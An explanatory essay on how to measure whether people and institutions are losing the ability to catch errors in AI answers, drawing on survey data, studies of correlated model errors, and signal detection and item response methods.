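# Is society losing its ability to check what AI says? How it could be measured, and what the evidence shows

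## What it means for a society to be able to check AI claims

A society's verification capacity is the share of false or unsupported claims reaching its people that either they or institutions acting for them catch. False claims and the practice of checking them are both old, but chatbots and search engines now answer questions in finished prose, often with links that the reader may never open. Researchers and pollsters have begun to ask how well people catch errors in these answers, and whether people are getting worse at it.

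Google places an AI-written summary, called an AI Overview, above its search results, with links to web pages. In January 2026, a Guardian investigation reported that one of these summaries told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid fatty food. Standard advice is the opposite, and specialists warned that the error could raise patients' risk of dying, according to Health Tech World's *Google’s AI health summaries risk patient harm, investigation reveals* (2026).

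To catch that mistake, a reader would have needed a reason to doubt it. Low-fat eating sounds sensible for almost anyone, and a wrong summary reads as smoothly as a right one. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes earlier research in which several people rated a chatbot as more reliable than web search because its answers "sounded reasonable". The reader would also have needed to know where to look, such as a cancer charity or a hospital dietitian rather than another page repeating the same advice. They would then have had to spend a few minutes looking or make a phone call. Finally, they would have had to judge what they found, including whether the linked page supports the sentence that cites it.

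The sources an AI cites often don't fully support what it says. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) cites a 2025 audit of several AI models with web access, in which between 50% and 90% of statements lacked full support in the cited sources. It also cites a large experiment in which links raised people's trust in AI search results even when the links were wrong or invented. Links can therefore help careful readers check a claim, but they can also reassure less careful readers who don't follow them. Readers who never doubt an answer don't find out whether they could have checked it.

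People now routinely encounter claims made by AI. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports that the company has 1.2 billion weekly users. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports on a nine-country survey by Simon and two colleagues. In the six countries with earlier data, 51% of respondents use a standalone AI system such as ChatGPT every week. Search engines also show AI-generated answers to people who did not seek them out, and 57% of respondents had seen or engaged with such answers in the past week. The share using AI to get information rose from 24% in 2025 to 38%.

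### Skill, habit, access and institutions

Talk of people "losing the ability to check" runs together four things that can move separately.

Skill is how well someone checks when they try. One example is lateral reading, judging a source by leaving it to see what others say about it. Habit is how often they try. Access is whether they have the money and time to consult a source independent of the AI. Institutions are the newspapers, regulators, fact-checkers, journal reviewers and medical charities that check a claim once on behalf of many people.

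The World Economic Forum's *Why humanity must learn to trust differently in the GenAI era* summarises UNESCO's idea of media and information literacy, which includes knowledge, attitudes, skills and practices for finding, evaluating and validating information. Educators have reason to combine these into one teaching goal, but the combination is awkward to measure because a fall in the total would not show which part had fallen.

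A person may be willing and able to check an AI's health claims but have no doctor to check them with. In a February and March poll, KFF (2026), a US health research organisation, found that 32% of adults had used AI for health information in the past year. Of those users, 19% gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason, and 18% gave having no regular provider or being unable to get an appointment (38% among users under 30). The poll also found that 58% of those who used AI for physical health later followed up with a doctor or other provider. That figure is not a checking rate, since people also see doctors to get treatment. Some users were also still deciding whether to see a provider, and 41% of AI health users gave wanting to look things up before making that decision as a major reason.

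People's confidence that they can spot false AI claims is a poor measure of whether they can. In a May poll by KFF (2026), 56% of adults felt confident that they could tell true from false in health information from chatbots, including 69% of those who use AI for health at least monthly and 51% of everyone else. Frequent users may be more confident because practice has made them better at spotting errors or because familiarity has made them comfortable, and asking about confidence can't show which.

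There is better evidence about people's habit of checking AI claims than about their ability to check them, though it is partial. *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*, The Decoder's article on the Reuters Institute's annual news survey, reports that only 4% of people who get news from chatbots regularly click through to the original sources. How well the other 96% would judge those sources if they opened them is unknown.

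*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examined 489,283 pairs of a chatbot answer and the user's next message. Where the answer contained something checkable and the user engaged with it, 28.7% of users asked for support or disputed the answer. The data cover only what users typed back, so a user who confirmed the answer elsewhere without saying so would count as accepting it. The paper also found that 31.9% of answers invoked research, experts or another outside authority, while only 1.33% contained a written web address, which makes the sources harder to find. The archived copies may have lost some links that users saw on screen, but the gap is very wide.

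Institutions caught the pancreatic cancer advice. A newspaper investigated, and specialists judged the answers. Google then removed some of its health summaries, as Patient Safety Learning noted. OECD's *Google AI Overviews Spread Harmful Health Misinformation* (2026) now records the episode in a public monitor of AI incidents. A patient who searched after a bad summary was removed benefited from this check without knowing about it.

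Such checks cover very little of what AI says, however. When Aral and colleagues ran identical searches across the world in 2025, 58% of the health queries returned an AI answer. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of dangers from AI, argues that AI output will exceed what fact-checking and peer review can handle, because both are limited by speed and staffing. This forecast is plausible, but if it is wrong and institutions expand to keep up, a society could keep its ability to check AI claims even while individuals check less.

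### Claims by AI, claims about AI, and spotting AI

The question of whether society is losing its ability to check what AI says is mainly about claims made by AI, such as diet advice. A company's announcement that its model passed a safety test is instead a claim about AI. Checking it requires access to the model, the test and the results, which few outsiders have.

Telling whether a machine produced a given picture, voice or text is a narrower task that is often treated as a substitute for both. The World Economic Forum article cites experiments in which people identified AI-generated faces with about 62% accuracy, compared with the 50% expected from guessing between two equally common options. That figure is worrying for anyone who relies on photographs as proof, but it has little bearing on the cancer patient, who already knows an AI wrote the summary and is still unsure whether to eat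 fat.

Some evidence suggests that people can get worse at spotting false content without getting worse at telling whether AI made it. *The Verification Crisis* (2026), a survey of experts on AI disinformation, cites data in which people's accuracy at detecting fake news fell by 10.2 percentage points under sustained exposure, while their accuracy at detecting AI origin stayed stable. The experts surveyed wanted tools that show where content came from, and did not want AI to decide what is true. Knowing where a forged video came from resolves most of the doubt about it, but someone still has to check a written answer to a factual question even when its origin is known.

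### Does a second chatbot count?

Independent verification means checking a claim against evidence that does not come from the system that made it. Asking the same chatbot "are you sure?" is not independent verification, though it can feel like checking. In a small study in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants' final answers matched a wrong answer from ChatGPT in nine instances and differed from it in four. One reason participants gave for growing more confident was that ChatGPT repeated itself.

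Another company's chatbot is a separate system, so asking it seems to meet the definition of a check, but different models tend to be wrong about the same things. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on a large set of multiple-choice questions. When two models both erred, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the third expected from random choice. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even across companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model.

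*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives an example of why overlap between models' errors matters. Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, both accept the same false claim 0.5% of the time. If the weaker model makes every error the better one makes, the figure is 5%, and checking the better model's answers against the weaker one's catches none of the better model's mistakes.

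In tests on 15 models with downloadable weights, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. The figure should be lower in everyday use, because the tests paired each false claim with a true opposite, which made false claims far more common than in ordinary chatbot answers. Choosing the second model from a different family made the two models' errors less alike but barely changed how often both accepted the same false claim.

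Agreement among many models is also weaker evidence than it looks. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, conflicts with it, or does neither. The nine models' votes carried about as much information as two independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine equally accurate independent voters would almost always have been right when they agreed. "Right" meant matching the majority of 100 human annotators, so some of the errors are arguable readings of an ambiguous sentence.

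A second opinion can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labelling products for online shops, found that a panel of 21 model judges amounted to only about 2.6 independent votes but still outperformed each of its members. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) replaced one of seven judges' votes with a separate verification signal. This raised accuracy by more than ten percentage points when the vote was 4–3, but changed no decisions when at least five judges agreed.

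If someone at home asks two chatbots the same question and the answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong, which is a good reason to look further. Agreement between them is weaker evidence than the person probably thinks. If the second chatbot finds a hospital's diet page and the person reads it, they have checked the claim against outside evidence. But if it only replies "yes, that is correct", they have just another model's opinion, which may share the original error.

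### Two opposing expectations

Many researchers expect AI to weaken society's ability to check claims. People mostly use AI because it saves effort. In Simon's survey, 64% gave faster and easier answers as a main reason, and 21% said that AI gave them more reliable information than other sources did. When AI gives people a complete answer, they have less reason to compare sources, and the skill fades without practice, which researchers call deskilling. *The AI Risk Spectrum* raises the bleaker possibility that people give up on telling true from false because the effort no longer seems worthwhile. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) argues that as forgery gets cheaper, establishing the truth gets more expensive, and verification becomes a privilege.

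The hope that AI will improve checking starts from how little people checked before. In KFF's May poll, 36% of adults who use social media for health information said they verified it with a health professional every time or most of the time, and 21% said they checked a health agency's website that often. Against that baseline, a tool that finds the relevant guideline and explains it in plain words within seconds could be a large improvement. Aral and colleagues cite two randomised experiments in which AI search tools halved the time people spent on a task, with accuracy similar to ordinary search when the AI was right. The World Economic Forum article compares the arrival of AI to that of printing, broadcasting and the internet, each of which pushed people to learn a new kind of literacy. Google said in its *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026) remarks that it sends billions of clicks to websites,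 but that total doesn't show how many clicks there would have been without AI answers.

The experiments that Aral and colleagues cite also give some support to the pessimists, because people relied too heavily on the AI when it was wrong. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) likewise describes a study in which users were more likely to accept false claims when an AI supplied the supporting evidence. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how often the AI is wrong and whether people notice when it is.

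If AI answers keep getting more accurate, people could check them less and still believe fewer false things overall. Verification capacity would still have fallen, because people would catch a smaller share of the remaining errors. Whether that is a good trade depends on which errors remain, since wrong advice to a cancer patient may do far more harm than a wrong film date.

People who work on AI oversight, meaning the ways humans supervise and correct AI systems, follow this question because supervision depends on somebody noticing when a system's output is wrong. Developers already give part of that job to other models, a practice that Gorbett and colleagues call a default instrument of oversight, but it works only if the checking model does not share the error. If people also lose the habit of checking, fewer of them may be able to notice what the models miss.

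## How a change in checking could be measured

To catch a false answer, a person has to check it, use evidence from outside the system that gave it, and find the error. Verification capacity can therefore be written as a product of three chances:

share of errors caught = chance of checking × chance that the check is independent × chance that it succeeds

The second of these chances applies only to the answers that people check, and the third only to the independent checks. The calculation assumes that asking the same chatbot again catches no errors. This slightly understates how many errors are caught, because chatbots sometimes correct themselves when asked.

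Suppose a group of people gets 1,000 AI answers in year one, and 100 are wrong. Some years later, the AI has improved, so only 40 in 1,000 are wrong, and people have become less inclined to check. These figures are invented.

| | Year one | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong answers | 100 | 40 |
| Chance of checking | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Chance that the check is independent | 0.5 | 0.5 |
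| Chance that it succeeds | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Share of errors caught | 12% | 4% |
| Errors caught | 12 | 1.6 |
| Errors missed | 88 | 38.4 |

The catch rate fell by two thirds, while the number of missed errors fell by more than half. This table could support either the worry about vigilance or the view that the worry is overblown, but the second view depends on assuming that people ask the AI no more questions than before. If they ask three times as many, they miss about 115 errors in the later year, which is more than in the earlier year.

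In the example, an independent check succeeds 80% of the time in both years, so skill hasn't changed. The whole decline comes from the first factor, how often people check. The catch rate could have dropped by the same amount if skill had fallen and the habit of checking had held steady, but the remedy would have been quite different. Most published figures concern only one factor. For instance, the finding that 4% of people who get news from chatbots regularly click through to the sources is about the first.

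### When checking depends on the answer

The multiplication uses the same chance of checking for every answer, so it works only if people check wrong answers as often as right ones. There are good reasons to doubt that they do.

In the year-one example, people check 300 of the 1,000 answers. If they are good at spotting suspect answers and check 60 of the 100 wrong ones, they catch 24 errors. If the wrong answers happen to sound convincing and people check only 10 of them, they catch 4. A survey would show the same 30% checking rate in both cases. Now suppose that by the later year people check only 100 answers but choose them well, so that they check 30 of the 40 wrong ones. They catch 12 of the 40 errors, a catch rate of 30%, which is higher than in either year-one case even though they check two thirds fewer answers.

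The formula should therefore use the chance of checking *given that the answer is wrong*. Surveys and browsing records can't supply this figure alone, because estimating it requires a sample of answers already marked as right or wrong. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), a study of errors in AI-written text, concludes that fluent language and citations can hide factual mistakes from the people evaluating them. That would push the figure down towards the bad case, at least for well-written errors.

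People may also check less because AI has improved. Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, models how readers decide what to do with a research paper, and the same reasoning applies to an AI answer. Checking is better than trusting when the expected damage from an error is larger than the effort of the check. Suppose a wrong answer wastes an hour on average and a check takes four minutes. If 10% of answers are wrong, trusting one blindly loses six minutes on average, so the check is worth making. If 4% are wrong, the average loss is 2.4 minutes, and it makes sense to stop checking. *Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (2025) presents another economic model, in which the agents that supply answers to users can build on a cheaper AI model with a higher error rate. Agents that do so verify more to compensate.

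People could reasonably check AI answers less as the answers improve. But that would hardly be reasonable for questions about a cancer patient's diet, where checking is worthwhile even if errors are very rare. A measure that pools all kinds of question can't show which kinds people are checking less.

The third factor may also depend on the error rate. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed experiments in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. The students knew in advance how common the cancerous cells would be. When these made up 10% of the images, the average student missed 51.1% of them, and miss rates were lower when the cells were more common. Taking a majority vote of seven students raised the miss rate in the 10% condition, because when individuals are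 wrong more often than not, the majority is wrong even more often.

Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. If it holds for AI answers, people will miss a larger share of errors as errors get rarer, even if they try just as hard. Sorting cells by eye is very different from looking up a medical guideline, so I would not expect the effect to be the same size. But a test in which half the items are false would probably overstate the share of errors people catch in daily life, where they meet one false answer in 25.

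### Discernment and suspicion

The chain of three chances doesn't count correct answers that people wrongly reject. Someone who rejected everything an AI told them would catch every error but learn nothing from the correct answers.

Signal detection theory separates the two things. In this theory, every claim gives a reader some feeling of falseness. False claims give more of it on average than true ones, but the two groups overlap. The reader flags any claim that exceeds some threshold. Two numbers then describe the reader. The first, d′ (read "d prime"), is the distance between the two groups, and the second, c, is the position of the threshold.

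Both come from two rates. The hit rate H is the share of false claims that the reader flags, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of true claims that they flag. In the standard version, which *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) uses to study when AI models act, the formulas are:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and about 84% becomes 1. A d′ of 0 means the reader can't tell true from false at all. A c of 0 means the reader doesn't lean either way, and with hits defined as above, a negative c means the reader leans towards calling things false.

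If people flag 70% of false claims and 30% of true ones, z(0.7) is 0.52 and z(0.3) is −0.52, so d′ is about 1.05 and c is 0. If some years later they flag 80% of false claims and 45% of true ones, d′ is about 0.97 and c is about −0.36. They have become slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones, and they catch more false claims than before because they are more suspicious of claims in general.

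When most answers are right, that rise means doubting many more correct answers to catch a few more errors. Among 1,000 answers with 40 wrong, the first group flags 28 of the wrong answers and 288 of the right ones. The second flags 32 and 432, so it catches four more errors but doubts 144 more correct answers.

Batailler, Brannon and colleagues, in *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News*, argue that many studies of misinformation have failed to separate these two things. They also define a hit the other way round, as calling real news real, so a *positive* c means a leaning towards "fake". Anyone comparing c across publications has to check how each one defines a hit. The formulas also assume that the two bell curves have equal spread. A perfect score gives an infinite d′, so researchers have to adjust extreme results before calculating it.

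*Echoes of Doubt* (Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which suspicion rose but discernment did not. Some of the 897 Canadian participants watched a two-minute video on how people can use AI tools to make political disinformation, and then all of them judged four genuine and four fake news items. Those who had seen the video called more items fake, and the effect was about as strong for genuine news as for fake. Average d′, which measures discernment, was close to zero in both groups, at 0.14 with the video and 0.12 without. Because each person judged only eight items, the shift in c was too noisy to count as a separate finding, so the evidence for extra suspicion comes from the pooled verdicts.

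Warnings don't always have that effect. *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 33 experiments with games and videos that teach people how manipulation works, and found that they consistently improved discrimination. The Canadian video may have had a different effect because it gave no tips on how to spot a fake.

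People's tendency to accept claims that fit their own views can also distort a comparison over time. *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem* (Gawronski, Ng and colleagues, 2026) separates this tendency from discernment and the overall threshold. If the false items in a later test happen to fit test-takers' views better, people will accept more of them, and the result will look like a loss of skill or greater credulity even though neither has changed.

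### Following good advice, overriding bad advice

Researchers who study people working with AI use a related concept called appropriate reliance, which means accepting AI output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Accepting wrong output is over-reliance, and rejecting right output is under-reliance. In signal detection terms, rejecting a wrong answer is a hit, and rejecting a right one is a false alarm. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection to people whose job is to catch a system's inaccurate or unfair outputs.

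*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) illustrates why the parts need to be reported separately. In the experiment, 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. One group saw only the system's verdict. Another also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical details, each with an explanation. Final accuracy was 61.8% in the first group and 66.9% in the second, which looks like better judgement.

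The better-informed group scored higher mostly because it agreed with the system more often, and the system was usually right. It followed correct advice more often than the other group (77.4% against 67.8%) but overrode wrong advice less often (35.4% against 43.8%). Those rates give a d′ of roughly 0.38 for the better-informed group and 0.31 for the other, so it was only slightly better at telling right advice from wrong. Its c was about 0.56 against 0.31, a clear shift towards accepting advice. Someone who accepted all the advice would have scored 75%, more than either group, without catching any errors. Accuracy is a good measure of how well people do with an AI system, but it can rise while they catch fewer of the system's errors.

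Another approach asks people for their own answer before they see the AI's. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) lists the outcomes that matter when the two differ and one of them is right. Someone who was wrong can switch to the AI's correct answer or stick with their own. Someone who was right can hold firm against a wrong AI answer or give way. Two ratios follow, for which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) writes out the formulas:

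relative AI reliance = switches to a right AI answer ÷ all cases where the person began wrong and the AI was right

relative self-reliance = times the person kept their own right answer ÷ all cases where the person began right and the AI was wrong

If a person's first answer is wrong in 20 cases where the AI is right, and they switch to the AI's answer in 15 of them, their relative AI reliance is 0.75. If their first answer is right in 10 cases where the AI is wrong, and they keep it in 4 of them, their relative self-reliance is 0.4. Relative self-reliance comes closer to measuring how often people catch the AI's errors.

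The two ratios still omit cases where the person and the AI both start out wrong, even if the person then looks the matter up and gets it right. These cases are especially important when measuring whether people check what AI says. One example is a cancer patient who already believes that low-fat food is healthy and reads an AI summary recommending it. Most people who ask a chatbot a question also have no first answer of their own, so the ratios suit experiments better than everyday use.

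Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance and found no agreed way of measuring it. Thirteen reported over-reliance, ten reported relative AI reliance, and some reported several measures. They also write that little research has explored how reliance develops over time. This is the main gap for a question about decline, because one-off experiments that use different measures can't be combined to show a trend.

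### Errors that get harder to spot

A simple way to look for a decline would be to give people the same test every few years, but this soon becomes difficult with AI answers because their errors keep changing.

Developers tend to fix obvious mistakes first. The remaining errors are more plausible, which lowers d′ even when the judge stays the same. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) shows this effect, though its judge is an AI model and not a person. The same model told right answers from wrong ones with a d′ of 5.08 when the wrong answers had nothing to do with the question, 3.07 when they were easy to rule out, and 2.57 when they were hard to rule out.

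How well people detect errors also depends on the kind of error. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) compared several kinds of flaw in written reasoning and found that omissions were the hardest to detect, for both people and AI models. Unlike a contradiction or an invented fact, a missing premise leaves nothing on the page to point to. If developers eliminate invented facts sooner than omissions, the remaining errors will be the kind people are worst at noticing.

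A fixed test therefore becomes outdated. For example, a test written in 2023 might be full of the invented book titles that chatbots often produced then. People could do well on it for years while missing most of what current systems get wrong. Making a new test each time from current AI answers avoids this problem, but if the average score falls from 60% to 45%, we can't tell from the scores alone whether people have got worse or the questions have got harder.

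Designers of long-running school tests face the same difficulty. They deal with it by including some unchanged questions, called anchor items, in each new test alongside fresh ones. They then use the anchors to put the old and new tests on one scale, with a statistical method called item response theory.

In its simplest form the theory gives each person an ability θ and each question a difficulty b, on the same scale. The chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference:

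chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − b))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. The natural logarithm of the odds of a correct answer equals ability minus difficulty (θ − b), so the linking is easy to do by hand if one assumes for simplicity that everyone tested in a given year is equally able.

Suppose ability in year one is set to 0 and people get 60% of the questions right. The log-odds of 60% are 0.41, so the questions have a difficulty of −0.41. Some of them are reused as anchors in a later year, when people get 55% of the anchors right, for log-odds of 0.20. The anchors' difficulty is still −0.41, so ability must now be about −0.20. People get 45% of the fresh questions right, for log-odds of −0.20, so the fresh questions have a difficulty of about 0.

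People's ability fell by about 0.2 and the questions' difficulty rose by about 0.4, so roughly a third of the drop from 60% to 45% comes from lower ability and two thirds from harder questions. Without the anchors, the whole drop would have looked like lost skill.

This method works only if the anchors stay as hard as they were, and with AI errors they may not. Once newspapers have run enough stories about lawyers citing court cases that a chatbot made up, an anchor item about an invented court case becomes easier for reasons that have little to do with general skill. Using many anchors helps, because analysts can spot and drop an item that shifts when the others don't. But if all the anchors drift together, analysts can't use arithmetic alone to distinguish the drift from a change in people's skill.

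Anchors for true-or-false judgements also have to include both true and false claims, or the scale will mix discernment with suspicion. Barajas and John (2023), in *Signal Detection Theory Approach to Predicting Immunity to Pandemic Vaccine Fake News*, applied item response theory to people's verdicts on 17 true and 17 false vaccine headlines, so the method can be used with this sort of material. But they ran only one test, with no later test to link it to.

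Even a perfectly linked test can show only whether people are as good as before at catching errors of a given difficulty, not whether they catch the errors now reaching them. Measuring that requires testing people on a sample of current AI answers, without holding difficulty constant. People's scores on the linked scale could stay the same while they catch a smaller share of the errors they meet each year, if those errors keep getting harder to catch.

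### Age, period and cohort

A decline on a well-linked test could arise in three ways, which social scientists call age, period and cohort effects.

An age effect is a change that people go through as they get older, regardless of the year. A period effect changes everyone's behavior at about the same time, as the arrival of AI summaries at the top of search results might. A cohort effect is a lasting difference between people born around the same time and other generations, which might appear among those who did all their schoolwork with a chatbot available. If 20-year-olds in 2026 check less than 50-year-olds, they may grow out of it or keep the habit for life, and a single survey can't show which. In an aging population, an age effect alone would produce a trend in checking even if every generation behaved the same way at the same age.

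Repeating the survey can't by itself separate the steady effects of age, birth year and calendar year, because a person's age plus their year of birth equals the current year. If one set of yearly effects fits the data, adding 1 to both the age effect and the birth-year effect and subtracting 1 from the calendar-year effect gives another set with exactly the same predictions. A bigger sample doesn't solve this, because the same equation holds for everyone in it.

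A sudden drop in checking at every age in the year a product launches is hard to explain by ageing or birth year, since neither changes overnight. The evidence that the product caused the drop is stronger if it reaches some countries later than others and the drop follows it. Without such a drop, researchers have to rely on an assumption from outside the data, for example that people's checking skill hardly changes through their thirties and forties, and their conclusion is only as reliable as that assumption.

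Following the same people avoids the problem that the group called "AI users" keeps changing. Simon's survey found that the share of people getting information from AI rose from 24% to 38%. Suppose the original users check 30% of answers and the newcomers check 10%. The average among users then falls from 30% to about 23%, even though nobody has changed their behaviour. But a study that follows the same people can't separate the effects of ageing from those of the passage of time, since its participants get a year older every year.

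Measuring any change also requires a baseline from before it began, and few exist for AI. In *Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Lai, Nimmo and colleagues (2025) reviewed 86 articles and reports about the technology's harms to the information environment. Nine claimed to measure an effect, all through one-off surveys or lab experiments. Lai and colleagues suggest looking first at hospitals and courts, which keep records and have fewer outside influences than society at large. A hospital could log each AI suggestion, what the doctor did with it and how the patient fared, which would cover most of the chain from AI output to outcome. These records would describe only doctors, though, and the public might behave differently.

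### More claims than anyone can check

The share of claims that people check can also fall because there are more claims. A simple ratio describes this load:

load = claims arriving in a period ÷ claims that people can check in that period

With a load of 10, people can check at most one claim in ten, however skilled and willing they are. In year one, people checked 300 of 1,000 answers. If they only had time for 300, and the number of answers grew to 3,000, the chance of checking would fall to 0.1, as it does in the later year of the table. The survey result would be the same, but the cause would be a lack of time rather than laziness or lost skill.

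In Kuhle's analysis, when writing takes almost no effort and the attention available for checking stays fixed, the number of papers grows without limit. Readers still verify the same number, so the share verified shrinks towards zero. An institution that counted only its completed checks would see no change and might conclude that nothing was wrong.

The model also predicts which papers readers stop checking. Readers ignore papers by authors with poor reputations, trust papers by authors with good ones, and check those in between. Suppose a reader gains 1 point from using a correct result and loses 2 from using a wrong one. If a check takes 0.3 points of effort, readers check papers whose chance of being right is between 30% and 85%. If it takes 0.6, because so many papers compete for the same attention, that range narrows to between 60% and 70%. At two thirds of a point the range disappears,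 and readers choose which papers to use by reputation alone. If AI answers follow the same pattern, people would stop checking answers from the well-known systems, whose mistakes reach the most readers.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) make a similar argument about work in general in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. Computing power keeps lowering the cost of getting a machine to do a task, while the cost of verifying the result depends on experienced people and on how long mistakes take to show. A compiler, which translates code into a form a computer can run, catches some coding mistakes within milliseconds, but a bad investment may not be apparent for years. They define a "measurability gap" as the share of tasks that AI can do affordably minus the share whose results people can verify affordably, and expect it to widen.

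The gap is a flawed number to track because it ignores how much the tasks AI can do overlap with the tasks people can afford to verify. If AI can do 70% of tasks and people can verify 50%, the gap is 20 points. But if only 30% of tasks fall into both groups, then 40% of all tasks are ones that AI can do and nobody can afford to check, twice what the gap suggests. The paper separately defines the overlap, which it calls the verifiable share, and that figure would be more useful.

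Both papers are theoretical, and neither measures a load. Catalini and colleagues think the gap will keep growing unless society invests heavily in verification. In Kuhle's model, the process can reverse if AI reduces the time needed to check faster than it reduces the effort needed to write. Readers then go back to checking authors they had ignored or taken on trust. This hopeful case for AI-assisted checking depends on the second factor in the chain, however. Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to verify AI produces false confidence, because the models miss the same errors.

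A raw count of AI claims overstates how much checking is needed, because many claims don't need a check and one check can serve many readers, as it did when Google removed some of its health summaries. But a chatbot writes its answer for one person, and a correction in that conversation usually helps only that person. The same number of AI claims could therefore require much more checking in one year than in another if fewer of them appeared in public, where one reader's check can help others.

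## Repeated surveys of what people say they check

The chance that someone checks at all has the longest record of the three chances that make up verification capacity, because pollsters can ask people about it. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, has surveyed adults about how they use and judge media since 2005. Few of its questions mention AI, because it wrote most of them with websites and social media in mind, but they are the closest Britain has to a baseline from before chatbots.

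### Two decades of Ofcom surveys

The early survey questions were more about safety than about whether information was true. *UK Broadband Internet Users Becoming More Security Conscious* (MarkJ, 2010) reports that in 2009, 51% of internet users looked for "professional" signs such as a padlock symbol before typing in personal details. Professional Security reports that the share of users with concerns about the internet fell from 70% in 2005 to 50% in 2011, when 84% felt confident online. General confidence has changed little since then, at 87% in 2018 and 89% in 2025.

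The questions closest to verification were about how internet users check whether something is true. Ofcom's *Adults’ Media Use & Attitudes report 2020* (2020) gives three years of answers. The share who made no checks on factual information they found online was 27% in 2017, 23% in 2018 and 29% in 2019. For articles on social media, it was 23%, 18% and 26%.

Reported checking barely changed between the first and last years, though comparing only the last two would suggest that it had collapsed. Each wave included nearly 1,900 adults, so chance alone could produce a difference of three or four points, but probably not six or eight. Something else apparently moved the answers up and then down again, three years before ChatGPT came out. A similar swing today would therefore be weak evidence that AI had caused it.

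These figures also leave out the people who presumably check least. Ofcom's *Adults* (2019) describes the question on factual information as one for internet users who consider whether what they read online is true. One in ten said they didn't consider this at all.

The definition of a check was also broad. It included seeing whether the same information appeared on other websites, which almost half of those asked in 2018 said they did. But it also included noticing that a site looked professional or that its address looked genuine, and a polished site full of errors would pass both. The share of people who verified information independently was well below the 72% that the regulator reported as checking in 2018.

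Answers to more recent questions suggest that people are becoming more vigilant. Ofcom's *Adults’ Media Use and Attitudes Report* (2025) found that 38% of adults in 2024 always or mostly considered whether news on social media was true, up from 33% in 2023. Among online adults who had heard of AI, the share who at least sometimes wondered whether AI had made what they were looking at rose from 37% to 50%. But people who wonder whether something is true may not check it, and only 24% of people who share news online said they always check its reliability first.

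The answers about trust don't show Britons becoming readier to believe AI either. In 2024, 52% of adults who knew of AI said they would trust an AI-written article less than a human-written one, about the same as in 2023. Even among people who use AI, 41% would trust the human-written article more and 28% the AI-written one, a wider gap than in 2023. *Media audiences are engaged, but selective and skeptical* (Price, 2026) reports that in the 2025 survey, 57% trusted AI-generated news less.

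### Questions with a right answer

A few of the regulator's questions test what people know or would do. In one, people see Google results for walking boots and say why the ones marked as advertising are at the top. In another, they see a fake email from a parcel company and say how they would respond. The table shows these alongside the questions about habit, by year of interview.

| What the question measures | Share of those asked | Change of method between years |
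|---|---|---|
| Makes no checks on facts found online | 27% (2017), 23% (2018), 29% (2019) | None |
| Makes no checks on articles seen on social media | 23% (2017), 18% (2018), 26% (2019) | None |
| Always or mostly considers whether social media news is true | 33% (2023), 38% (2024) | None |
| Knows that the top search results are there only because someone paid | 48% (2018), 49% (2019), 54% (2023), 51% (2024), 52% (2025) | After 2019 and after 2024 |
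| Thinks that sites a search engine lists must be accurate and unbiased | 20% (2018), 20% (2019), 23% (2023), 27% (2024) | After 2019 |
| Responds safely to a fake scam email | 88% (2022), 86% (2023), 83% (2024), 82% (2025) | After 2024 |

Answers to the advertising question have changed very little over many years. Information Today's *Media literacy in the UK* (2016) reported that about half of search users could spot a paid result. Respondents could choose more than one reason for the placement, but were counted as correct only if they chose payment alone. ClickZ's *A majority of web users don't recognise ads in search results* reports that 60% chose payment and 49% chose only payment. The other 11% knew that someone had paid but also thought the results were the most relevant or the most popular.

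The belief that listed sites must be accurate looks more worrying. The share holding it rose four points between 2023 and 2024, to 27%, which is more than chance would easily produce. Ofcom treats the rise as a sign that understanding of search engines is getting worse. But the share giving the right answer, that some listed sites are accurate and some aren't, has hardly fallen over the longer run. It was 62% in the 2016 report, 58% in 2019 and 62% in 2024.

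The share of people who either didn't think about accuracy or gave no clear answer fell from about 22% in 2019 to 12% in 2024. The growth in misplaced trust therefore seems to have come mostly from people who had never given the matter much thought. Someone who assumes that a website is accurate probably catches about as few errors as someone who never wonders, so this change may have barely reduced society's ability to check. Part of the change may not be real, because the surveys up to 2019 used interviewers in people's homes and the 2024 one used an online form, and people say "don't know" at different rates in the two settings.

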